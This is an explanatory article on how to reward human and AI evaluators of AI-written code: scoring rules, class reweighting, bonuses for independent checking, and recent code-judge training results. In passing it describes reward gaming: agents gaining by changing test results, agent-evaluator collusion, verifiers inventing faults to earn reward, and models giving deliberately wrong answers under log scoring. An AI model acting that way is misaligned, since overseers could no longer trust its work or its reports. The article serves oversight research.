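# How to reward evaluators of AI outputs when the correct answer can or cannot be observed

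## Who is rewarded, by whom, and who can see the truth?

Evaluator reward design is the problem of how to reward whoever judges the output of an AI system. The judge may be a person, another AI model or an automatic procedure such as a test suite. People rely on its verdict to decide whether to use the output, and developers often use the same verdict to train the AI. Older versions of the problem exist in forecasting, crowdsourced labelling and law enforcement. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument that an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of detection and the penalty. Economists later added that enforcers need incentives too, and the evaluator of an AI is in the enforcer's position.

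Computer code is a good place to study how to reward evaluators, partly because they are already needed there. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) observes that AI systems quickly come to write more code than people can thoroughly check. Suppose an AI submits a function that returns the number of days between two dates, and claims that the function is correct. An evaluator examines it and approves or rejects it. The function may handle everyday dates correctly but treat 2100 as a leap year, which it is not, so a mistaken approval could go unnoticed for decades.

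### Three parties and two rewards

The AI that writes the function is the agent, the judge is the evaluator, and whoever sets the rewards of both, such as the company that trains them, is the designer. (Agarwal and colleagues call them solver, auditor and principal.) One system can fill two of these roles. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator are part of the same model, and that the reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's internal code.

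The agent's reward depends on the evaluator's verdict. For example, the agent might get 1 point if the evaluator approves its function and 0 if not. The evaluator's own reward cannot depend on the verdict alone, because an evaluator that earned a point for every approval would do best by approving everything, and likewise for rejections. Its reward has to depend on how the verdict compares with something else, ideally the true label (whether the function is actually correct). When nobody has the true label, the designer must find a substitute.

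In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a language model to judge whether a coding agent had resolved a software issue. The model earned +1 when its yes or no agreed with the result of the unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) and −1 otherwise. *ExecuCritic* (2026) similarly derives the critic's target verdict from running the program.

Both systems learn from scores. Hu and Chong use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" toward a behaviour only when the training signal locally raises the probability of that behaviour. A model can be incentivized in this sense without reasoning about its reward or deliberately pursuing it.

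An evaluator can go wrong in two directions. A false approval accepts an incorrect function, and a false alarm rejects a correct one. They seldom cost the same. Agarwal and colleagues write down what each outcome is worth to the designer:

| Outcome | Value to the designer |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, evaluator raises no flag | 1.0 |
| Incorrect answer, evaluator catches it | 0.5 |
| Agent declines to answer | 0.1 |
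| Correct answer, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Incorrect answer, false approval | −1.0 |

The numbers are meant mainly as a ranking. The table shows the designer's values, which are separate from the rewards given to the agent and the evaluator. The designer chooses those rewards hoping that the behaviour they produce will score well in the table, and the rewards may be very different from the numbers in the table.

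### What an arrow from the truth means

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, offer a precise way to describe who can see what. They use causal influence diagrams, graphs in which circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. An arrow marks a direct influence. When it points into a decision, it means that the decision-maker has that piece of information at the time of deciding. Their diagram of code evaluation turns on four nodes:

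- Y, the true label: whether the code is correct.
- D, the agent's answer, here its claim that the code is correct.
- E, the evaluation: the label that the evaluator thinks most probable, given what it can see.
- U, the agent's reward, which is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise.

U depends on D and E, and no arrow runs from Y to U. The agent earns its point by matching the evaluator's opinion of the code, so the truth affects the reward only through that opinion. If an arrow runs from Y to E, the evaluator sees the truth, and the distinction between matching the opinion and matching the truth hardly matters. Otherwise, the evaluator has to infer Y from other evidence, such as the function's text or the output of some tests.

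The truth can still matter when there is no arrow from it to the reward. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects all of these, so anyone reading the reports can make a decent guess about it. But the developers don't measure sunshine, so they cannot make the reward depend directly on whether an answer about it was right. Similarly, a leap-year error shows up in the output for some dates, which the evaluator may or may not have tried.

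In the diagram, a variable is observable at a decision if an arrow runs from the variable to that decision, and latent otherwise. The same fact can therefore be observable for one party and latent for another, and its status can change over time. Astronomers had inferred the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent for all of them until September 1846, when Johann Galle pointed a telescope at it. In the diagram, the telescope adds an arrow from the planet to Galle's decision. Having data about a variable is not enough to make it observable. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser scans to a human operator. The shapes of nearby objects are latent for both the operator, who receives every point but cannot interpret them, and the AI on board, which may estimate the shapes very well.

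Friedl and colleagues give the evaluator no reward of its own and assume it reports its best guess. They prove that, even then, feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent. To ask why an evaluator would report its best guess, or work to form a good one, we need to add a second diamond, R, for the evaluator's reward. An arrow runs from E to R, and the designer must decide which other nodes also have arrows into R.

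The shape of such a graph can tell us about an agent's incentives before we assign any probabilities. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) develops graphical criteria for incentives, and finds that an agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if there is a directed path from that variable to the reward. In code evaluation, test results lie on such a path because they inform E, which feeds into U. An agent can therefore gain by changing the test results even if the code is no more correct than before.

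### Four cases

With R in the diagram, the situations that a designer can face differ in where an arrow leaves Y and when the information arrives.

| Case | Example in code | Arrow from Y | What the evaluator's reward can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label seen while judging | The date function only has to accept dates within one ordinary year. The evaluator runs all 133,225 pairs of dates against a trusted calendar. | To E | The label, at once |
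| Label revealed afterwards | The company runs the function once, on 5,000 closed loans. A month later the bank's own records confirm or contradict every figure. | To R, after the verdict | The label, after a wait |
| Label revealed for a sample | The agent submits 100 functions. A senior engineer picks 5 at random and spends a day establishing whether each is correct. | To R, for 5 functions in 100 | The label for the sample, and nothing certain about the rest |
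| Label never revealed | The code contains a failure too subtle for any available reviewer to detect. | To neither | Only substitutes, such as test results or other evaluators' verdicts |

The loan example shows why we must specify who can observe the label and when. On the day of the verdict, the label is latent for everyone. By the time the designer rewards the evaluator, the designer can observe the label, which is enough to base R on it.

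Labels that an evaluator can see while judging are rare in most fields, but less so in code. Edsger Dijkstra held that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he allowed for exceptions, since a function with finitely many possible inputs can be tested on all of them. For larger domains, program verifiers can check a mathematical proof that code meets a formal specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses such a verifier as the source of reward in training.

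### Passing tests is not the same as being correct

Most code is never proved correct, so tests usually stand in for the true label. In automated program repair, a patch that passes a particular test suite is called plausible. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a correct patch, which meets the requirement on all inputs. Test results can be wrong about correctness because tests cover only a sample of those inputs and can themselves be flawed.

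Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, measured how far off. They had the model Claude Opus 4.8 repair 500 real software issues, and 85.0% of its patches passed the hidden tests. Then AI auditors searched for further inputs on which a passing patch failed and the known good patch succeeded. Only 58.2% of the 500 survived. In whole numbers, 425 patches passed and the audit overturned 134 of them, which is nearly a third. (The paper speaks of about a quarter, because its figure of 26.8% takes all 500 issues as the base.)

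Even the audit is a measurement that uses the known good patch as its standard. Wu and colleagues warn that two patches can behave differently on some inputs and both be acceptable, for instance when the requirement doesn't specify what should happen on those inputs. They want evaluations to keep an "uncertain" category for such cases, so a designer who pays for a careful inspection of a sample may not get a definite label for every item in it.

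Formal proof removes the sampling problem, since a verified program is right on every input that the specification covers. But Ma and colleagues state that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches what somebody meant by an informal request. When the model had to write specifications itself, only about 56% passed an audit, and most of those that failed covered too little of the behaviour that the issue called for.

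Hu and Chong describe their test results as ground truth, but an evaluator rewarded for agreeing with tests learns, at best, to predict the test results. When those results are wrong, it is still rewarded for agreeing with them.

### Honest and truthful

An evaluator can be honest and still be wrong. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the true label, and honest if it states what the speaker considers most likely. In their example, a football referee must decide whether a player is offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. The linesmen report offside and the referee gives offside, but this time the linesmen are mistaken. The referee's call was honest but not truthful, and nobody in the referee's place could have done better.

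A different referee believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, although their reports are always right. When they signal that a goal was onside, he discounts the signal and rules it offside. He too is honest, since he says what he believes, but his mistaken view of the linesmen keeps him from using the information they gave him.

The definitions also apply to code. An evaluator that studies the date function carefully but overlooks the year 2100 and approves it has made an honest false approval. If an evaluator approves the function while believing it is broken, and the function actually works, it has given a truthful verdict dishonestly.

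Designers can check an evaluator's verdicts against labels when they have them, but they cannot check what the evaluator believed. The football example suggests a way to reward honesty anyway. Suppose an infallible video check reviews every call after the match, and the referee earns a reward for each call he got right. The referee who trusts his linesmen then does best by always saying what he believes most likely. Rewarding truth therefore produces honesty, but this depends entirely on having the video to show which calls were right.

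### Two ways for a report to fail

A reward must prevent dishonest reports, in which the evaluator believes one thing and reports another. A badly chosen reward can cause them, for example by deducting points whenever an evaluator disagrees with other evaluators who approve everything. Agarwal and colleagues also raise the possibility that an agent and its evaluator collude.

The other failure is a careless report, which even an honest evaluator can give. Suppose 90 of the agent's 100 functions are correct. An evaluator with this information can honestly approve every function without opening a file, because "correct" is its best guess for each one.

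Rewards can also favor carelessness. Hu and Chong's rule gives +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. Suppose the designer has the true labels. An evaluator that approves everything gets 90 matches and 10 mismatches in 100 functions, so its expected reward (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is 0.80 points per function. A careful evaluator that makes 2 false approvals and 2 false alarms in the same 100 averages 0.92. But careful checking takes a person time and a model computation. If that effort is equivalent to losing 0.15 points per function, the careful evaluator is left with 0.77, less than it would have got by approving everything.

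Hu and Chong's results show the same pattern of verdicts, though the cause may be different in their model. Before any training, the model caught 51 of 14,704 failed runs and approved 12,555 of them. After reinforcement learning it caught 9,426, and its overall accuracy rose from 57% to 78%. About 66% of the runs in the test set had passed, so an evaluator that approved every run would have scored about 66%. That is the right baseline, and the gain over it is about 12 points. Hu and Chong balanced passing and failing runs in the reinforcement learning data, so approving every run there would earn an average reward of zero.

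*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) models an evaluator that first chooses how hard to work, which determines its chance of judging correctly, and then chooses what to report. By the paper's standard, a good reward should make working as hard as possible and then reporting honestly an equilibrium, meaning that no evaluator can gain by changing its own strategy alone. This should also be the equilibrium that pays everybody best. Without this second condition, evaluators might settle into a different equilibrium in which they all approve everything and none of them gains by being the only one to read the code.

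## What reward makes an evaluator report honestly when the true label is revealed later?

Once an evaluator has read the code and formed an opinion of it, a good reward gives it no reason to report anything else. Whether it reads carefully is a separate problem, which depends on how much effort that takes. Honest reporting is easiest to arrange when the true label is revealed later. In the loan example, the designer can wait for the bank's records and then base the reward on both the report and the label.

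Let p be the probability the evaluator assigns to the function being correct. Let y be the true label, which is 1 if the function is correct and 0 if it isn't. The function is already one or the other, so p only measures how unsure the evaluator is.

### One point for a match

The simplest reward is one point for a verdict that matches the label and nothing otherwise. An evaluator that believes the output is correct with probability p expects p points from approving and 1 − p from rejecting, so it does best by approving whenever p is above 0.5. That verdict is an honest report as Friedl and colleagues define it.

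But the verdict contains very little information, because an evaluator approves a function whether it puts the probability that the function is correct at 0.51 or 0.99. If those probabilities are accurate, about 49 in 100 functions approved at 0.51 are broken, compared with 1 in 100 approved at 0.99, and the company can't tell from the verdict which kind it has.

The literature also shows some confusion about whether matching works at all. The appendix where Friedl and colleagues give the referee example also cites a theorem that no scoring rule can elicit the mode, or most probable value. The mode is what they mean by an honest answer, so the theorem seems to contradict the lesson of the example.

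The theorem, from *The mode functional is not elicitable* (Heinrich, 2014), does not rule out matching for verdicts on code. It concerns continuous quantities (real-valued, with a general Lebesgue density), such as the exact time a function takes to run, whereas code correctness has only two possible values. For discrete labels, *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) confirms that matching elicits the mode and adds, citing earlier work, that it is essentially the only rule that does.

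Matching fails for an exact running time because each exact value has probability zero, so the evaluator expects no points whatever it names. Other rules fail too, because a density can have a very tall peak so narrow that it contains almost none of the probability. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler point out that we then can't be sure, however many observations we make, that any of them fell near the peak. They prove that the problem remains even if the density is continuous and has a single peak. If we round the time to the nearest millisecond, the labels are countable again and matching elicits the most likely millisecond.

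### A reward for a stated probability

To distinguish a belief of 0.51 from one of 0.99, the designer can ask the evaluator for q, its probability that the function is correct. The expected reward must then be highest when q equals the evaluator's actual belief, p. The reward 1 − |q − y|, which deducts the distance between the stated probability and the label y, does not meet this condition. Its expected value is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is linear in q. If p is 0.8, this value increases all the way to q = 1, so the evaluator does best by claiming to be certain.

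Squaring the distance solves this. The reward 1 − (q − y)² is based on the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950. If the function is correct, the evaluator earns 1 − (1 − q)², and if it is incorrect, 1 − q². Weighting these by their probabilities gives the expected reward:

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²]
= 1 − p + 2pq − q²
= 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The evaluator's report affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p and negative otherwise. So the expected reward is highest when the evaluator reports its actual probability, and any other report lowers it by the square of the difference. An evaluator with p = 0.8 expects 0.84 points if it reports 0.8, 0.80 if it reports 1, and 0.75 if it reports 0.5.

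*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same situation in a classroom, where students predict whether their classmates' homework is correct, and an instructor then checks some of it and scores the predictions. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the student's true belief. This definition permits ties, so even a reward that is the same for every report is proper. Matching is also proper if we read any q above 0.5 as approval, but all reports above 0.5 then earn the same reward. To learn the probability itself, the designer needs a strictly proper rule, such as the Brier reward, under which every report other than the true belief has a lower expected score.

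So is the logarithmic rule. It gives ln q if the function is correct and ln(1 − q) if it is incorrect. The expected reward is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), with slope p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), and the slope is zero only at q = p. The two rules differ most when a confident evaluator turns out to be wrong:

| Stated probability for code that turns out to be incorrect | Brier reward | Logarithmic reward |
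|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | −2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | −4.6 |
| 0.999999 | 0.000002 | −13.8 |
| 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

The Brier reward hardly distinguishes between reports of 0.99 and 0.999999, even though one failure in a hundred is very different from one in a million if the function controls a pacemaker. The logarithmic rule does distinguish them, but its penalty has no limit, so a single mislabelled function can cancel the reward from any number of good reports. As we saw earlier, test results often mislabel functions. A designer using this rule would probably want to cap the stated probability at, say, 0.999.

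### When one mistake costs more than the other

The company still has to decide whether to run the function. Suppose it gains g by approving correct code and loses l by approving incorrect code, both compared with rejecting it. Approval is worth pg − (1 − p)l on average. This is at least zero when

p ≥ l/(g + l).

If a broken loan function loses nine times as much money as a working one earns, then l = 9, g = 1 and the threshold is 0.9. The company should reject the function if the probability that it works is 0.51 and approve it if the probability is 0.99.

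Agarwal and colleagues' values for their designer give a g of 1.3 (the difference between 1.0 and −0.3 for correct code) and an l of 1.5 (the difference between 0.5 and −1.0 for incorrect code), so the threshold is about 0.54. The exact threshold means little because the values mainly rank the outcomes.

The designer can make the evaluator's reward reflect the stakes by giving 1 point for approving correct code, −9 for approving incorrect code and 0 for any rejection. The evaluator then does best by approving code only when its probability p that the code is correct is above 0.9. An evaluator with p = 0.8 will therefore reject a function that it believes is probably correct. That report is dishonest if "reject" means "this code is incorrect", so the designer should define the verdicts as "safe enough to run" and "not safe enough to run".

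Alternatively, the designer can collect q with a Brier reward and apply the threshold to it. The evaluator doesn't need to know the stakes, and different users can apply different thresholds to the same report. The bank might require 0.9 for its loans, while someone drawing a chart for an internal meeting might accept 0.6.

These two methods are closely related. Suppose the evaluator states q, and the designer then draws a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If q is at least t, the designer approves the function and gives the evaluator y − t points. Otherwise the evaluator gets nothing. Approval earns the evaluator p − t points on average, so the evaluator gains from it when p is above t and loses when p is below t. Stating q = p therefore gives the best expected reward for every t. Averaged over t, the expected reward is pq − q²/2, which is half the q-dependent part of the expected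 Brier reward.

The Brier reward weights every threshold equally. A designer who only cares about decisions near 0.9 could instead draw the threshold t mostly from that range. The evaluator would then earn more for distinguishing 0.85 from 0.95 and hardly anything for distinguishing 0.2 from 0.4.

### When almost all the code is correct

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 functions and 950 of them are correct. Under the matching rule, an evaluator that approves everything without checking earns an average of 0.95 points per function. A more attentive evaluator notices something suspicious in 30 of the 50 incorrect functions and in 38 of the 950 correct ones. If it rejects all 68, it gets 912 approvals and 30 rejections right and averages 0.942 points. It earns less than the first evaluator even though it found most of the incorrect functions.

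The matching rule is working as intended here. Of the 68 suspicious functions, 38 are correct, so "correct" is still the best guess for each of them. An evaluator that maximizes its reward will honestly approve all 1,000 functions without reporting its suspicions.

An evaluator earns a higher Brier reward on average if it reports its suspicions. If it states 0.95 for every function, it averages 0.953. If it states 0.56 for the suspicious functions and 0.98 for the others, it averages 0.964. This improvement is small and may not justify the effort of looking. The difference is much greater with stakes of 9 to 1, where approving a correct function earns 1 point and approving an incorrect one loses 9. Approving everything earns 950 − 9 × 50 = 500 points, or 0.50 per function. Rejecting the 68 suspicious functions earns 912 − 9 × 20 = 732 points, or 0.73 per function.

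Many developers deal with the imbalance by reweighting the classes. Here, each incorrect function would count 19 times, so that the 50 incorrect functions weigh as much as the 950 correct ones. Approving everything or rejecting everything then earns an average of 0.50, while the attentive evaluator earns 0.78. This gives evaluators a strong incentive to distinguish good code from bad, but it has three drawbacks.

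- **The threshold moves to the base rate.** The evaluator now does best by approving only if p ≥ 19(1 − p), which means p ≥ 0.95. It rejects anything that looks worse than average, and more than half of its rejections are false alarms. If the company's stakes call for a threshold of 0.9, the evaluator will reject a function at 0.93 that the company should run. If the agent improves until 99% of its code is correct, reweighting moves the threshold to 0.99, although nothing about the stakes has changed.
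- **Stated probabilities become wrong.** A Brier reward with these weights is highest in expectation at q = p/(p + 19(1 − p)). For the suspicious functions, the evaluator should state 0.06 when it believes 0.56. The designer can reverse this by multiplying the stated odds by 19, but anyone who takes the number at face value will be misled.
- **Label errors weigh more.** If a faulty test fails a correct function, the designer counts that mistake 19 times.

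A designer who knows the stakes should therefore base the weights on them. Balancing the classes is easier to justify for teaching a model to recognise rare failures, provided someone readjusts the threshold afterwards.

Lu and colleagues discuss a V-shaped rule, taken from earlier work on motivating effort, that builds the base rate into the reward. The reward depends only on whether the report is above or below the prior (the base rate) and whether the code is correct. Reporting the prior itself always earns 0.5 points. With a prior of 0.95, a report below it earns 1 point if the code is incorrect and about 0.47 if it is correct. A report above it earns about 0.53 if the code is correct and nothing if it is incorrect. Approving everything and rejecting everything both average 0.5, so an evaluator can't gain from knowing the base rate alone. Errors on incorrect code again count 19 times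 as much as errors on correct code, which puts the threshold at 0.95, as with reweighting.

### Model judges trained on revealed labels

Most code judges from 2025 and 2026 learn from unit-test results, which developers can produce in unlimited numbers. Their rewards are mostly variations on the rules above.

Hu and Chong first trained the model to imitate written analyses by a stronger model, then applied their matching reward. After imitation, the model caught 62% of the failed runs, and reinforcement learning raised this only to 64%. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect on false alarms, reducing them from 9,401 to 4,242 among 28,741 passing runs.

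The test runs came from three collections, and we can compare the model's accuracy on each with what it would get by approving everything:

| Source of the runs | Approving everything | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 68% | 52% | 62% |
| SWE-Rebench | 65% | 71% | 78% |
| SWE-Smith | 66% | 66% | 82% |

On R2E-Gym, the trained judge is less accurate than a judge that approves everything. Hu and Chong suggest that they had too little training data from this collection. Their training set, balanced between passing and failing runs, could also be part of the reason. When two thirds of all runs pass, a run that a judge trained on balanced data puts at 0.5 has about a 0.66 probability of passing, so the judge may be rejecting many runs that are probably fine. Hu and Chong plan to try other ratios, which would help show whether the balance is a cause.

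Making the judge choose between two outputs also prevents blanket approval. *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to pick the better of two programs. The model earned 1 point for a correct choice, 0.5 for an incorrect one and 0 for an answer in the wrong format. The half point rewards the model for using the right format even when it chooses incorrectly, and doesn't affect which program it should choose.

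The judge was tested on 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each problem, it compared pairs of candidate programs over eight rounds, and the program with the most votes won. The winner passed all tests on 84.7% of the problems, compared with 76.0% for random selection and 83.2% for a reward model with 16 billion parameters. A perfect judge would have reached 87.0%.

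These percentages are close because the choice of program usually made no difference. Every candidate passed on 83 problems and none passed on 17, which leaves about 31 where the choice mattered. On those, the small judge chose a passing program 28 times and the larger model 26 times. Both are far better than chance, but a difference of two problems is not good evidence that one judge is better. The small judge has a clearer advantage in cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 scored 86.3% and 85.5% with the same voting procedure but cost at least 273 times as much to run.

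A comparison also gives the designer less information than a verdict, because it can rank programs without showing whether the best one works. On the 17 problems where every candidate failed, the judge still picked a winner.

Training on revealed labels is difficult because the labels belong to older work. In Qin and colleagues' study, the labelled problems were easier than the new ones, and weaker models had written the candidate programs. Adding a small set of more recent examples to the training data did not help. Using that set to learn how much weight to give each older example raised accuracy on hard problems by 3.9 percentage points compared with adding it to the training data.

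The critic in *ExecuCritic* writes a short comment and then a verdict, and its score is the probability it assigns to "pass". Training maximizes the log-likelihood of the actual test result, which is the logarithmic scoring rule. A further term penalizes the critic unless it scores a passing program at least 0.2 above a failing program for the same task. The paper reports that this term prevents the critic from giving nearly the same score to everything.

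However, the combination is no longer a proper scoring rule. If the critic estimates that one program is slightly more likely to pass than another, it can reduce its expected penalty by exaggerating the difference to as much as 0.2. This is acceptable if the designer only wants a ranking, but it is a problem if they compare the score with a threshold such as 0.9.

*ExecuCritic* scored 66.9 on a 100-point measure of how well the critic orders candidate patches, compared with 55.8 for a model trained on test results without a critic. The system ran only the most promising candidates, so test executions per solved task fell from 18.6 to 10.7. Average success on six programming benchmarks rose from 44.9% to 48.3%, but the program writer trained together with the critic, so this gain doesn't come from better judging alone. When the critic only reranked the output of a fixed writer, success rose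 from 40.1% to 42.5%.

### Scoring your own answer

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) applies the Brier score to a model that answers a question and then gives the probability that its answer is correct, so the model is both agent and evaluator. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one, minus the squared difference between that number and the probability it gave.

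Under the earlier formula, the model can't increase its reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and accurately stating a probability of 0. When it reports honestly (q = p), its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its actual probability. Damani and colleagues prove that the same holds for bounded proper rules more generally, if the reward for correctness is large enough.

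Adding the logarithmic score to a one-point reward for a correct answer can favor deliberately wrong answers. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports its confidence q as p, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.19 when p = 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with q = 0 earns 0, so the model should prefer it unless it can find an answer that is at least 65% likely to be right.

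A separate evaluator cannot make the code wrong, so the logarithmic rule should be safe for it. Experiments by Damani and colleagues are consistent with this. They also trained separate models to judge the answers, some with logarithmic loss and some with squared loss, and measured each model's calibration error. This is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence. On the questions used for training, the error was 0.07 with logarithmic loss and 0.09 with squared loss. On six other datasets, it was 0.24 with logarithmic loss and 0.33 with squared loss.

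The combined model started from Qwen2.5-7B and was trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. One or both of the relevant paragraphs were removed from two thirds of the examples, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Adding the Brier term to a reward for correctness reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. On mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

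On the six datasets it wasn't trained on, the model's calibration error was 0.21, much lower than the 0.46 from rewarding correctness alone but seven times its error on HotpotQA. A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy on the questions where the designer applies it, but it can't ensure that the model's confidence is accurate on other kinds of questions. Later work has still adopted the method. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, keeps the same reward and also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

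### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

All of these rewards compare a verdict or a probability with a label. Suppose an evaluator rejects the date function, claiming that it fails when both dates are the same. The function handles that case correctly, and its actual fault is that it treats 2100 as a leap year. The verdict matches the label, so the evaluator gets its full reward. But a programmer who relies on the explanation will try to fix code that already works, and the evaluator may well approve the next function with a leap-year error.

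Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most research on supervising AI systems only measures whether judges reach the right verdict. They assembled solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and other fields, and experts marked the errors in the flawed ones. Each model tested gets one score for judging whether a solution is correct or flawed, and another for identifying the same error as the expert.

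One part of their coding data, designed for this problem, contains arguments that reach the right verdict about a program but don't identify the actual error. The model has to explain what is wrong with the argument, so knowing whether the program works is not enough. But the scoring depends on another judge, a Claude model that decides whether two descriptions refer to the same error.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) rewarded a verifier for its reasons as well as its grade. The verifier reads a mathematical proof, lists its faults and grades it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and the one experts had given the same proof. Shao and colleagues recognised that the verifier could get full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right grade and inventing the faults.

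A smaller issue is that absolute distance elicits the median, as Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler note. Suppose the verifier assigns a 40% chance to a proof deserving 0, 20% to 0.5 and 40% to 1. Its expected reward is 0.6 for reporting 0.5, but only 0.5 for reporting 0 or 1, so it should report 0.5, the grade to which it assigned the lowest probability. This may be reasonable for grades on a scale, but it isn't an honest best guess in the sense of Friedl and colleagues.

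Shao and colleagues added a second verifier to deal with the invented faults. Experts scored a sample of the first verifier's analyses, and the second verifier learned from these scores to judge whether the stated faults exist and whether they justify the grade. The first verifier's reward was the product of its score for the grade and the second verifier's score for the analysis, so a correct grade earned nothing if the analysis scored zero.

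The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades remained as accurate as before. This suggests that a model can learn to give better reasons without reaching less accurate verdicts. But the quality scores came from the second verifier, which had also supplied the reward during training. Some of the increase could therefore reflect analyses that this verifier scores higher but that are no more accurate. An independent check by experts would be better evidence.

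Multiplying the two scores can also discourage an evaluator from reporting a fault it suspects but can't identify. Imagine an evaluator that is 60% sure a function is broken but can't find the fault. If it rejects the function and makes up a reason, the second verifier may score the reason 0, and the evaluator gets no reward. If it approves the function and lists no faults, it has a 40% chance of full reward, so it can do better by approving code it believes is probably broken.

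The designer could avoid this by giving the evaluator a Brier reward for its stated probability q and a separate bonus for each genuine fault it identifies. As long as the bonus doesn't depend on q, the evaluator still does best by stating its actual probability, and it can say 0.4 without explaining why. A small deduction for each false claim would discourage long lists of guesses.

Lu and colleagues score written reviews in a similar way. A language model divides the instructor's reviews into separate points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct, and checks whether the student's review agrees with, disagrees with or doesn't mention each one. A proper scoring rule then applies to each point, and silence counts as reporting the prior. Making up an opinion is therefore no better than saying nothing. This guarantee depends on the language model interpreting the reviews correctly,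 and somebody has to establish the truth about every point.

An evaluator that reports a bug in code can often supply the evidence. For example, it can claim that the date function returns 2 for the number of days from 28 February to 1 March 2100, when the right answer is 1. Anyone can check this by running the function. An approval is harder to support, because one correct output doesn't show that the function works on every other input.

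## How can an evaluator be paid to check carefully when the AI is usually right?

A proper scoring rule rewards an evaluator for reporting what it believes, regardless of how much work it did to form that belief. If nearly all of an AI's code is correct, an evaluator can honestly approve every function without reading it and still earn a high reward. The designer therefore has to make reading the code worth the effort.

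### When accepting is the better choice

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out when a person who sees an AI's answer does best to accept it. The alternative is to work out an answer independently, which costs effort λ. A correct final answer earns γ and an incorrect one loses β. Let P_AI be the probability that the AI's answer is correct, and P_H the probability that the person's own answer would be. Accepting is then worth P_AI γ − (1 − P_AI)β on average, and working independently is worth P_H γ − (1 − P_H)β − λ. Accepting is at least as good when

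P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

If the person did not mind effort, they would accept the AI's answer whenever the AI was at least as reliable as they were. The last term lowers that threshold, so a rational person will sometimes accept an answer they know is less reliable than their own.

The earlier example of 100 functions fits this condition. Careful checking was right 96% of the time and took effort worth 0.15 points, and each verdict gained or lost 1 point, so the threshold is 0.96 − 0.15/2 = 0.885. Approving everything is right 90% of the time, which is above the threshold, so the evaluator has no reason to check carefully. Doubling both the reward and the penalty raises the threshold to 0.9225, which makes careful checking worthwhile. But if the agent then improves until 95% of its functions are correct, and careful checking is still right 96% of the time, the evaluator goes back to approving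 everything.

An evaluator who is unbiased and knows all the probabilities can still over-rely on the AI in this way, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the work to them. Holstein and colleagues therefore propose adding a bonus θ for each correct answer the evaluator works out independently. A bonus of λ/P_H, about 0.16 points in the example, exactly offsets the effort. But the designer has to know which answers the evaluator worked out independently.

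### A bonus for working independently

Holstein and colleagues tested two such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's label and its confidence. They could accept the label or open a screen with 16 possible labels and classify the photograph themselves. The maximum pay was the same in all three groups of 60.

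| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it correctly | None | 3p on every photograph | 6p, only where the AI's confidence was low |
| Accepted the AI's label | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
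| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The fixed bonus nearly eliminated open acceptance, but people worked faster and were slightly less accurate. Many chose to solve the task but then entered the label the AI had just shown them. Some of these matches must be genuine agreement, since they also occurred without a bonus, but several participants said they had done it for the money.

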